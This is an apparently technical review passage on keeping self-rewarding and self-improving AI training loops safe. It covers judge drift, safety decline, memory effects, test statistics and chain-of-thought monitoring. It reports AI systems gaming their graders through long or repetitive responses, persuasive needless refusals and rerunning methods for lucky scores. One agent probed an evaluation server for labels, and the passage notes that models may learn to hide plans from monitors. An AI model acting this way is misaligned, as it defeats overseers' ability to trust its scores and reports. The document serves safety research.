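- The policy suddenly moves away from the starting model. In the mathematics experiment, the average difference between the two models' token probabilities rose sharply just as accuracy began to fall. Developers can measure this without any labels.
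- Responses become longer, more repetitive or more alike. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy raised its score by writing very long responses, repeating recent messages and reaffirming details for no reason. Filtering out some of these tricks and adding a reward based on length led to new ones.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more specific check, for models that also read images. The researchers took the cases where the reward function scored the model's response after reinforcement learning above its response before, and had a separate judge count how many of the higher-scoring responses were needless refusals, stock replies or safe-looking answers that did not help. A large share means the reward itself favours such answers. A safety loop could use the same check, preferably with people confirming a sample of the judge's verdicts.

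An updated judge can also go wrong in its own training. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a judge both for its verdicts and for writing criticisms that resembled human ones. Late in training, the reward for criticisms rose while the reward for verdicts fell, because the judge had learned to repeat the same criticism. Developers should therefore track a judge's verdicts separately from its criticisms.

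### Remedies

A second judge with different weights can catch tricks that work only on the first, but agreement between the two is limited evidence that a policy is safe. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, all the tricks learned against a 3-billion-parameter judge were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had not used in training. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, which come from the same developer, both gave high scores to the persuasive refusals that policies had learned against Qwen3 judges. Different weights also do not remove a bias that many judges share. When Africa and Mani had a separate reward model choose among the responses, sycophancy still rose in most runs, by an average of 1.5 points.

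Fresh human labels provide a standard that the policy has not been trained against. People need to label responses from the current round, because a judge can overfit to the examples used to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers tuned its instructions on 15 software repositories. It agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on those 15, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

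Even a small number of labels can be useful. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, so that the best version of the model is kept. For safety, people would label a random sample of each round's responses, including those the judge passed. If they read 300 passed responses and found none harmful, the true share of harmful responses among those passed would probably be below 1%. A sample that size could still miss a concentrated problem like the one in the three-round example, so developers would also need samples for each type of harm.

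The third remedy is to keep the judge from every earlier round and run it on new responses. This separates better answers from softer marking, which an average score cannot do. Suppose the average rises from 4.1 to 4.7 between the first and third rounds, and the developers have both judges score both sets of responses:

| | First-round responses | Third-round responses |
|---|---|---|
| First-round judge | 4.1 | 4.2 |
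| Third-round judge | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Both judges score the new responses only 0.1 points higher than the old ones. The other 0.5 points come from the third judge giving the same responses higher scores. A change like this would be a reason to stop and have people read the responses that the judges score most differently.

Developers could use a judge from an earlier round to provide the reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes the collapse of self-rewarding training on reasoning tasks to the policy producing its own reward, and finds that separating the reward from the current policy makes training more stable. An earlier judge cannot become more lenient as the policy changes, but the policy can still learn to exploit it, and developers would lose any improvement in later judges.

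An earlier judge also has the blind spots the model had at the start, so the responses people read should include some that every judge has passed.

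## Measuring the model's safety after each round

A model can become less safe while its own judge's scores improve, so developers need to test the model after every round, using requests and graders from outside the training loop. If they test only at the end and find a problem, they will not know which earlier version was still safe.

### Training that ignores safety

In *Absolute-Zero*, a self-training method, one model writes coding problems and then solves them. Running the code shows whether an answer is correct. The model earns reward for correct answers and for problems at a useful level of difficulty, but harm does not affect the reward. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after this training. All of them gave fewer safe responses afterwards, as did a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained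 on machine-generated planning tasks.

The researchers also ran the training themselves on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every 10 steps on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. The share of safe responses tended to fall throughout, which suggests that the damage accumulates. The damage was also hard to repair, as extra safety training at the end raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

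Some of these models began as base models, which normally have no safety training to lose. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, instead started with three small models that already followed instructions and refused nearly all harmful requests. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute-Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, which uses GRPO to improve mathematical reasoning. They measured refusals on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The table shows the results for EVOL-RL.

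| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 96.22% | 72.13% |

The pattern was similar with Absolute-Zero. In all the runs, the refusal rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps and ended at about 70% to 75%.

Both studies used loops that rewarded capability but not safety. They show that a model's safety training can wear off when safety is not rewarded, but they do not show that this would happen in a loop that rewards safe responses. In *SDGO*, which did reward them, attacks succeeded less often after training. The original loop used by Yuan and colleagues is closer to the loops in these two studies than to *SDGO*, because its five marking criteria do not mention harm.

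### Holding refusal in place

Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy that used transcoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They used 1,429 harmful prompts from three datasets to find the features that contributed most to refusals, and kept those common to all three. These made up 1.2% to 1.8% of the total. Switching them off in the Llama model cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, whereas changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect.

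During training, they penalised any change in these features:

$$L_{\text{capability}}(\theta)-\lambda\,D(\theta_0,\theta)$$

Training raises this quantity. The first term is the usual objective, *D* measures how far the chosen features have moved from their activity in the original model *θ*<sub>0</sub>, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The remedy kept refusals above 95% for all three models. It also held up with a larger model and a much longer run:

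| Run | Refusals without / with penalty | Capability score without / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 500 steps | 69.85% / 98.47% | 64.72 / 64.58 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24% / 95.81% | 45.82 / 45.37 |

A more conventional remedy, adding a reward from a separate safety model, preserved less safety and slowed the gains in capability.

The results are impressive, but over-refusal may be a serious problem. The researchers say only that the rate stayed below 18% on 1,000 harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A rate near that limit would make a model annoying to use. The study also gives the penalty's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and it reports the same refusal rate of 69.85% for two different models, so the results need an independent check.

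The penalty also only preserves the refusals a model starts with. It would not help a model recognise harms it had missed, and it could hold back useful changes to the same features in a loop meant to improve safety. Liu and colleagues say the method would work with self-rewarding training but did not test this.

### When only the memory changes

Safety can also fall when the weights stay fixed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents, language models that carry out tasks such as using websites or planning household chores, kept notes on how they had completed earlier tasks and read the three most relevant before starting a new one. Although all the earlier tasks were harmless, the attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, which has 100 harmful browser tasks,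 it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Because the weights had not changed, the researchers could test the notes' effect by removing them. In a version of the experiment where the agent added notes as it worked, the attack success rate for GPT-4o reached 51%. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, almost the same as at the start. The increase therefore came from the content of the notes, not the length of the prompt. Isolating the cause is harder after training, which spreads its changes across the weights.

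The notes mostly explained how to complete tasks, and seldom when to refuse them. But some of the rise in unsafe behaviour reflects greater competence. Reviewers examined cases in which an agent had become unsafe after reading notes. On household tasks, they attributed 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, mainly to the notes helping the agent format its answer correctly. Before reading the notes, the agent had looked safe partly because it failed at the harmful task. Developers should therefore count refusals separately from failed attempts. Notes about refusing harmful tasks reduced attack success, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

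The decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every 10. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began offering refunds too freely. Each test had only ten queries, so the timing is approximate.

Different kinds of behaviour can also decline at different speeds. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) tested groups of agents over 20 rounds. Agents that learned through memory lost their resistance to attacks more slowly than agents trained by reinforcement learning, but their truthfulness fell more sharply.

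For a system with a memory, developers need to test the model and its memory together, and save both after each round. Restoring the old weights while keeping the new notes in memory would not remove a problem that lies in the notes.

### What to test

Testing the model on the harmful requests used in training shows whether it has forgotten how to handle any it previously handled safely. A good result is only weak evidence that the model will handle other requests safely, because it has practised the ones in the test.

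**Harmful requests kept out of training** should include new requests and at least one type of attack that the model has never trained on. *Enmo Safety* shows why. Khan, K. S. and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised the instructions and filters around a model without changing its weights, and kept a revision only if it passed a test with about 90 harmful requests. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the final version had no failures in that test. In a later test, harmful requests presented as fiction, a disguise not used during the revisions, succeeded 13.3% of the time with the added instructions and filters and never without them. The 13.3% seems to come from only about 15 trials, so it is a warning sign and not a reliable estimate.

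**Harmless requests that sound sensitive.** These catch over-refusal, which rose slightly even in *SDGO*, where the reward penalised it.

Developers should test a model's general capabilities as well as its safety, because damage to those capabilities can look like an improvement in safety. For example, a model that can no longer write working code will also be worse at writing malware. Developers should also record how many responses reach the length limit. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose share of cut-off answers rose from 16.5% to 65.3% as it learned a wordier style, which made its training look far more damaging than it was. In a safety test, the limit could instead make a model look safer by cutting off a response just before the harmful part.

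A grader that played no part in training can catch a policy that has learned to get high scores from its training judge without becoming safer. The grader and its instructions should stay the same in every round, and the grader should be put through the same tests as the training judge.

**A sample checked by people** can catch mistakes that the judge and the outside grader share. As in tests of the judge, the sample should include responses that the grader passed, and reviewers should not know which round each response came from. When Khan and colleagues read the responses their grader had marked as failures, they found that many were false alarms. The grader had marked the model as obeying an instruction hidden in a document when its summary only mentioned the instruction.

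Developers should also rerun the same tests on the starting model after each round. Any change in its results is noise, since it has not been trained further. When Xu and colleagues gave an unchanged model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, the verdict changed on 7.5% of them, even though they had set the model to choose the most likely token at each step.

### How many requests are enough

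A model can pass every trial in a safety test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 120 trials, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 2.5%, so a test with no failures still allows a true rate of up to about 2.5% at the 95% confidence level. The 0% results in *SDGO* may be no more precise than this, because the 480 trials used only 120 requests, each in four disguises. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent trials with no failures.

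Comparing two models takes more trials, because both results are uncertain. For true failure rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number needed per model is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one when the rates are equal.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Trials per model |
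|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | About 290 |
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |

A few dozen requests would have been enough to reveal the collapse in refusals that Liu and colleagues found. But a test of several hundred requests could fail to show that a fairly safe model had become twice as dangerous. Comparing models on the same requests usually reduces the number needed, because some requests are harder than others for any model.

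Small tests can also raise false alarms about safety. Xu and colleagues first used 10 prompts to check whether self-training had weakened a model's refusals, and found a drop of 10 points. With 50 prompts, each answered four times, the drop disappeared. They then ran the larger test three times on the same saved models and measured changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second result was statistically significant and would have looked publishable by itself. They concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points.

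These measurements apply to particular saved models. The same training method can give different results each time, so showing that it reliably makes models safer also requires several training runs. Xu and colleagues recommend at least three.

### Lucky passes

Suppose every model in a series gives harmful responses to 2% of harmful requests, and developers will accept the first model that gives no harmful responses in 120 trials. Each model has a 9% chance of passing. If the developers test ten models, there is a 60% chance that at least one passes, even though all ten are equally safe.

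The risk is similar if developers keep a new version whenever it scores higher than the last. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured this risk in systems that revised the prompts, memory and tools around a fixed model. On average, 45.59% of the revisions accepted this way made performance worse. Their method reduced the figure to 2.78%. They measured performance at answering questions and writing code, not safety, but chance can affect a safety score just as much.

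Their method divides a total error budget among the rounds and accepts a revision only when there is strong evidence that any loss is below a preset limit. The guarantee covers the expected proportion of accepted revisions that break this limit, so a long run could still include a few. For safety, I would be stricter, since a single bad update can carry over into every later round. A simple way is to limit the chance of accepting any bad model to 5% and divide that by the number of planned tests, which gives 0.5% per test for ten tests. Failed attempts count towards the number of tests too, as in *SGM* (2025), which sets aside part of the error budget for every attempt.

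Reusing the same test requests is also a problem because developers may keep making changes that happen to suit those requests, even if the model never trains on them. *SGM* avoids this by using fresh test items for each decision. When fresh items require too many resources, Gao and colleagues demand stronger evidence from reused items, although this requires an estimate of how much reuse inflates the score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) limits the information the process gets about the test by revealing only whether each update passed.

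### A rule for continuing, stopping or going back

Khan and colleagues kept an update only if measured harm did not rise, refusals of harmless requests rose by no more than two points, and at least one of the two improved. Otherwise they restored the previous version. This rule is sensible, but it compared raw scores. It once rejected an update because a technical error had left one result missing, and one failure in 89 requests is a slightly higher rate than one in 90. The researchers then changed the rule to compare only requests that both versions had answered.

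A rule for self-rewarding training should allow for chance. Before the first round, developers could set three conditions for accepting a new model:

1. Its rate of harmful responses to unseen requests is lower than that of the last accepted model.
2. It refuses at most 3 percentage points more harmless requests than the starting model.
3. Its capability score is at most 5 points below that of the starting model.

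Each condition has to hold even at the unfavourable end of the margin of error. The second and third conditions compare each round's model with the starting model because small losses allowed in every round could add up to a large one.

If all three conditions hold, the developers continue from the new model. If harm has clearly risen, or the second or third condition fails, they return to the last accepted model and look for the cause before trying again. If the second and third conditions hold but harm has not clearly changed, they stop and keep the last accepted model.

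The results below are invented. Each percentage comes from 2,000 requests or questions. The developers planned three rounds, so each round gets a third of the 5% error allowance.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, training requests | 8.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Harmful responses, unseen requests | 9.0% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
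| Capability score | 70.0% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% |

In round 1, harm on unseen requests falls by 3 points, with a margin of about 1.8. Refusals of harmless requests rise by at most 2.1 points and capability falls by at most 3.6, so the developers accept the model and continue.

Round 2 looks excellent on the training requests, but harm on unseen requests rises by 2.5 points, with a margin of about 1.7. The developers find that the judge has been passing a type of attack missing from its training examples, so they correct the judge and train again from the round 1 model.

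The round 3 model meets the second and third conditions. Its harm rate on unseen requests is 0.5 points lower than the round 1 model's, but the margin of error is about 1.6 points, so the true rate could be about a point higher. A rule that kept any higher-scoring model would accept it, but these developers stop and keep the round 1 model because confirming such a small improvement would take about 34,000 requests per model. Before releasing the round 1 model, they test it one last time on requests they have not used for any earlier decision.

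## Using one model generation to judge the next

Developers can have a finished model judge a new one during training, and later have the new model judge its successor, instead of having a model judge itself between rounds. The judge stays fixed during each training run, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as a judge kept from an earlier round.

### Judging during pretraining

Developers usually teach safety after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. Tan and colleagues moved some of this teaching into pretraining. Their method, self-improving pretraining, dates from January 2026 and became the first part of their revised paper.

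The method cuts each document into an opening and a continuation of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. A finished model, acting as a rewriter, replaces an unsafe continuation with a safe one and copies a safe continuation unchanged. The same model, acting as a judge, scores candidate continuations for safety and quality. The candidates can include the original text, the rewrite and the new model's own attempts. Training then either uses DPO on the best and worst candidates or teaches the new model to reproduce the best one. The judge mostly picks the original or the rewrite at first, because the new model's early attempts are poor, but it picks the new model's attempts more often later.

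For the safety experiments, the researchers used the Llama 3.1 8B judge described earlier and trained a second copy of Llama as the rewriter. Without this training, Llama refused to rewrite unsafe text. The rewriter received a reward for a safe passage only if it copied the passage exactly. For an unsafe passage, its reward was the average of the judge's safety and quality scores.

The rewriter never changes a document's opening, even when it is unsafe. If developers cleaned up whole documents, the new model would rarely see abusive or dangerous text and would not learn how to respond to it. Suppose a web page opens with insults about immigrants and continues with more. If the rewriter replaces only the continuation, the model can learn to follow the insults with something harmless, which it will need to do when a user writes something similar.

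However, the safety judge isn't given the opening, so it could rate "then seal the container and leave the room" as safe even when the opening is about making a toxic gas.

### The safety gains

Tan and colleagues mainly tested the method on a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. They continued its pretraining on 257,154 passages from RedPajama, selected to include particularly unsafe material. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same data with ordinary next-token prediction. The table shows the share of each model's outputs that gpt-oss-120b, the outside evaluator, judged safe.

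| Safety test | Starting model | Ordinary training | Self-improving pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama passages with unsafe openings | 68.0% | 67.4% | 93.4% |
| RealToxicityPrompts (openings that may lead to toxic text) | 88.1% | 87.1% | 96.0% |
| ToxiGen (statements about minority groups) | 80.1% | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 85.2% | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| XSTest, harmful requests | 39.5% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
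| Weighted average | 76.9% | 75.5% | 91.1% |

The average rose by 14.2 percentage points, or 18.5% relative to the starting model, and the share of unsafe outputs fell from 23.1% to 8.9%. Stricter data filtering did not have this effect, and a third copy given ordinary training on the cleaner SlimPajama collection scored 77.0%.

The average hides a weak result on the requests most relevant to a chat model. After training, about half of the responses to XSTest's harmful requests were still unsafe. The figures for harmless requests do not measure over-refusal, because the evaluator checked only whether the text was safe and would have passed a needless refusal.

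In a second experiment, the researchers reset the model's weights and trained it from scratch. They measured "quality" as how often the evaluator preferred the model's continuation to one from the original Llama model.

| Training from scratch | Safe outputs | Quality, ordinary openings | Quality, unsafe openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original continuations | 85.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Rewrites only, no judge | 96.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
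| Judge chooses original or rewrite | 96.4% | 5.3% | 25.8% |
| Judge chooses rewrite or new attempt | 97.5% | 32.4% | 12.1% |

The best safety score was 12.3 percentage points above the baseline, a relative gain of 14.4%. Rewriting alone provided 11.5 of those points, so choosing between candidates added little to safety, though it did much more for quality.

In continued pretraining, the judge mattered more. The version that scored 91.1% used only the original continuation and 16 attempts by the new model, with no rewrites. Using one attempt instead of 16 lowered the score to 82.5%, and adding rewrites to the 16 attempts lowered it to 88.9%. The two main gains therefore come from different versions of the method, and neither version used all three kinds of candidate.

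A model can also score high for safety because it writes badly. When the researchers trained a model on its own single attempts without a judge, it collapsed into writing meaningless strings of words and symbols, and 99.5% of its outputs counted as safe, the highest score in that set of experiments. Poor writing may also explain why the baseline trained from scratch scored higher for safety than the original Llama model.

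### Whether the new model can judge

Tan and colleagues describe the finished model as the product of an earlier round of a self-improving cycle, but their experiments cover only one round. The judges were also newer and much larger than the 1.4-billion-parameter model being trained, whereas in such a cycle an older model would judge a more capable successor. The researchers argue that their small model was not just copying a larger one, because it beat the untuned Llama 3.1 8B on safety. But the judge was a specially trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, so beating the untuned version does not show that the small model had overtaken its judge.

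They did test whether the new model could judge its own text. In a follow-up experiment, the model wrote a short critique after each continuation and ended it with a verdict of safe or unsafe. It learned to write continuations and critiques at the same time, by reducing

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{continuation})+5\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{critique})$$

The second term trained the model to imitate critiques written by the judge. This raised the average safety score from 91.1% to 94.6%, even though the critique comes after the continuation. When the model wrote eight continuations and chose one using its own verdicts, the score reached 98.2%. Choosing at random would have given 95.6%, and letting the evaluator choose gave 99.4%.

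On XSTest's harmful requests, a version trained with four attempts per opening came close to its teacher but did not pass it:

| Who chose from eight responses | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Nobody (average of all eight) | 50.0% |
| New model | 73.5% |
| Judge used in training | 74.5% |
| Evaluator | 93.5% |

For about a fifth of the requests, a response that the evaluator considered safe was available, but the new model and its teacher each chose an unsafe one.

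The new model could also start judging nearly every passage safe. As its continuations became safer, nearly all the critiques it learned from ended in "safe". On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe passages, it called fewer than 10% unsafe. The researchers fixed this by training the critiques only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe continuation, which raised accuracy to about 86%. Any developer who trains a policy and a judge together will still need unsafe examples for the judge after the policy stops producing many.

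None of these tests used the new model to judge a successor. Small losses could add up over several generations. Suppose the first judge catches 90% of harmful responses, and each new judge learns to catch 95% of what its predecessor caught and nothing else. After three handovers, the judge catches about 77% of harmful responses. A new judge might also improve on its predecessor, for example by learning the general pattern in the predecessor's verdicts despite random mistakes in them. The hard-case test for judges from successive rounds would also work for judges from successive generations.

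### When the judge is weaker than the model

Developers usually want a new model to be more capable than the last, so an older judge may have to assess answers it does not fully understand. It might miss a dangerous step in a chemical procedure or accept a persuasive argument that a harmful answer is safe. The small Qwen3 judges described earlier rewarded needless refusals that came with convincing explanations.

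A judge weaker than the model it trains can still be useful, because checking an answer is often easier than writing one, and a strong model may already know what counts as harmful and need only a rough indication of what the developers want. A judge's special training also seems to matter as much as its size. When Tan and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter judge with gpt-oss-120b, the trained model's safety score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% on RedPajama and from 96.9% to 92.3% on ToxiGen, even though gpt-oss-120b also did the evaluation, which should have favoured the model it had trained.

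Researchers often measure supervision by a weaker model as the share of a performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered 75% of the gap between 60% and 80%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of its model Claude looked for ways to recover more of the gap. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that human researchers recovered 23% of it in seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five.

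That score measures performance on the chosen tasks, so it does not show that a weak model can supervise a stronger one's safety. A secondhand summary, *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, also reports that the gains did not carry over to production and that some agents gamed the test, one by probing the evaluation server for the correct labels.

### Automated researchers working on safety

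A later study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), does cover safety. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with adversarial requests. Opus 4.8 was much stronger than the models it trained, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters.

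For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate system then tested the result on three to five benchmarks and shared the score with all the agents. The agents could not use test data or copy responses from Claude or any larger model. About 74% of their methods used text that the target model had written itself.

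The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the target model's starting result and a perfect result that training had closed. A model that started at 60% and reached 90% had closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which heavily penalises uneven progress. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a geometric mean of 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. If any benchmark does not improve, the overall score is zero.

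For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. However, the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, including training against adversarial requests. The check for lost capability did not flag these drops because it could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points.

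The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year. These people spent up to eight hours developing ideas and submitted 30 in total, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

The agents had an advantage because they could test a method, see its score and try again, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of its lead could be luck. Chen and colleagues take the results as evidence that agents can find promising methods on a scale that people cannot match, not as a direct comparison.

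Monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cheating, so it could have missed tricks it did not recognise as cheating.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The two scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The model trained on those examples scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

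The researchers rejected solutions that made any of the ten behaviours significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested. The results are encouraging evidence that a slightly weaker model can help make a stronger one safer. But the same audit guided the search and provided the final score, so the score favours solutions that suit the audit. Sonnet 5 also wrote training data, and it did not have to rely on its own verdicts because it could see from the audit what had worked. The experiment therefore does not show how well an older model would judge a far more capable successor.

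### Keeping a model's reasoning from its grader

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A judge that reads it might catch a model planning to cheat. But if the judge's score lowers the model's reward, the model may learn to cheat without writing down its plan.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard aspirational and its guidelines early. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that, under one guideline, automated graders should not see a model's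 step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not later use of the model.

Developers have found this rule hard to keep. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says graders could see the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during some of their training, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the accidents had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now tests how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour during training and before release.

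An older model could still read a new model's reasoning as long as its findings did not affect the reward. One copy of the older model could grade the new model's answers and actions, while another read the reasoning and alerted people to signs of cheating or harmful intent. The grader would miss some harm that the reasoning would have revealed. If developers repeatedly changed the training until the alerts stopped, they could also favour models that hide their plans.
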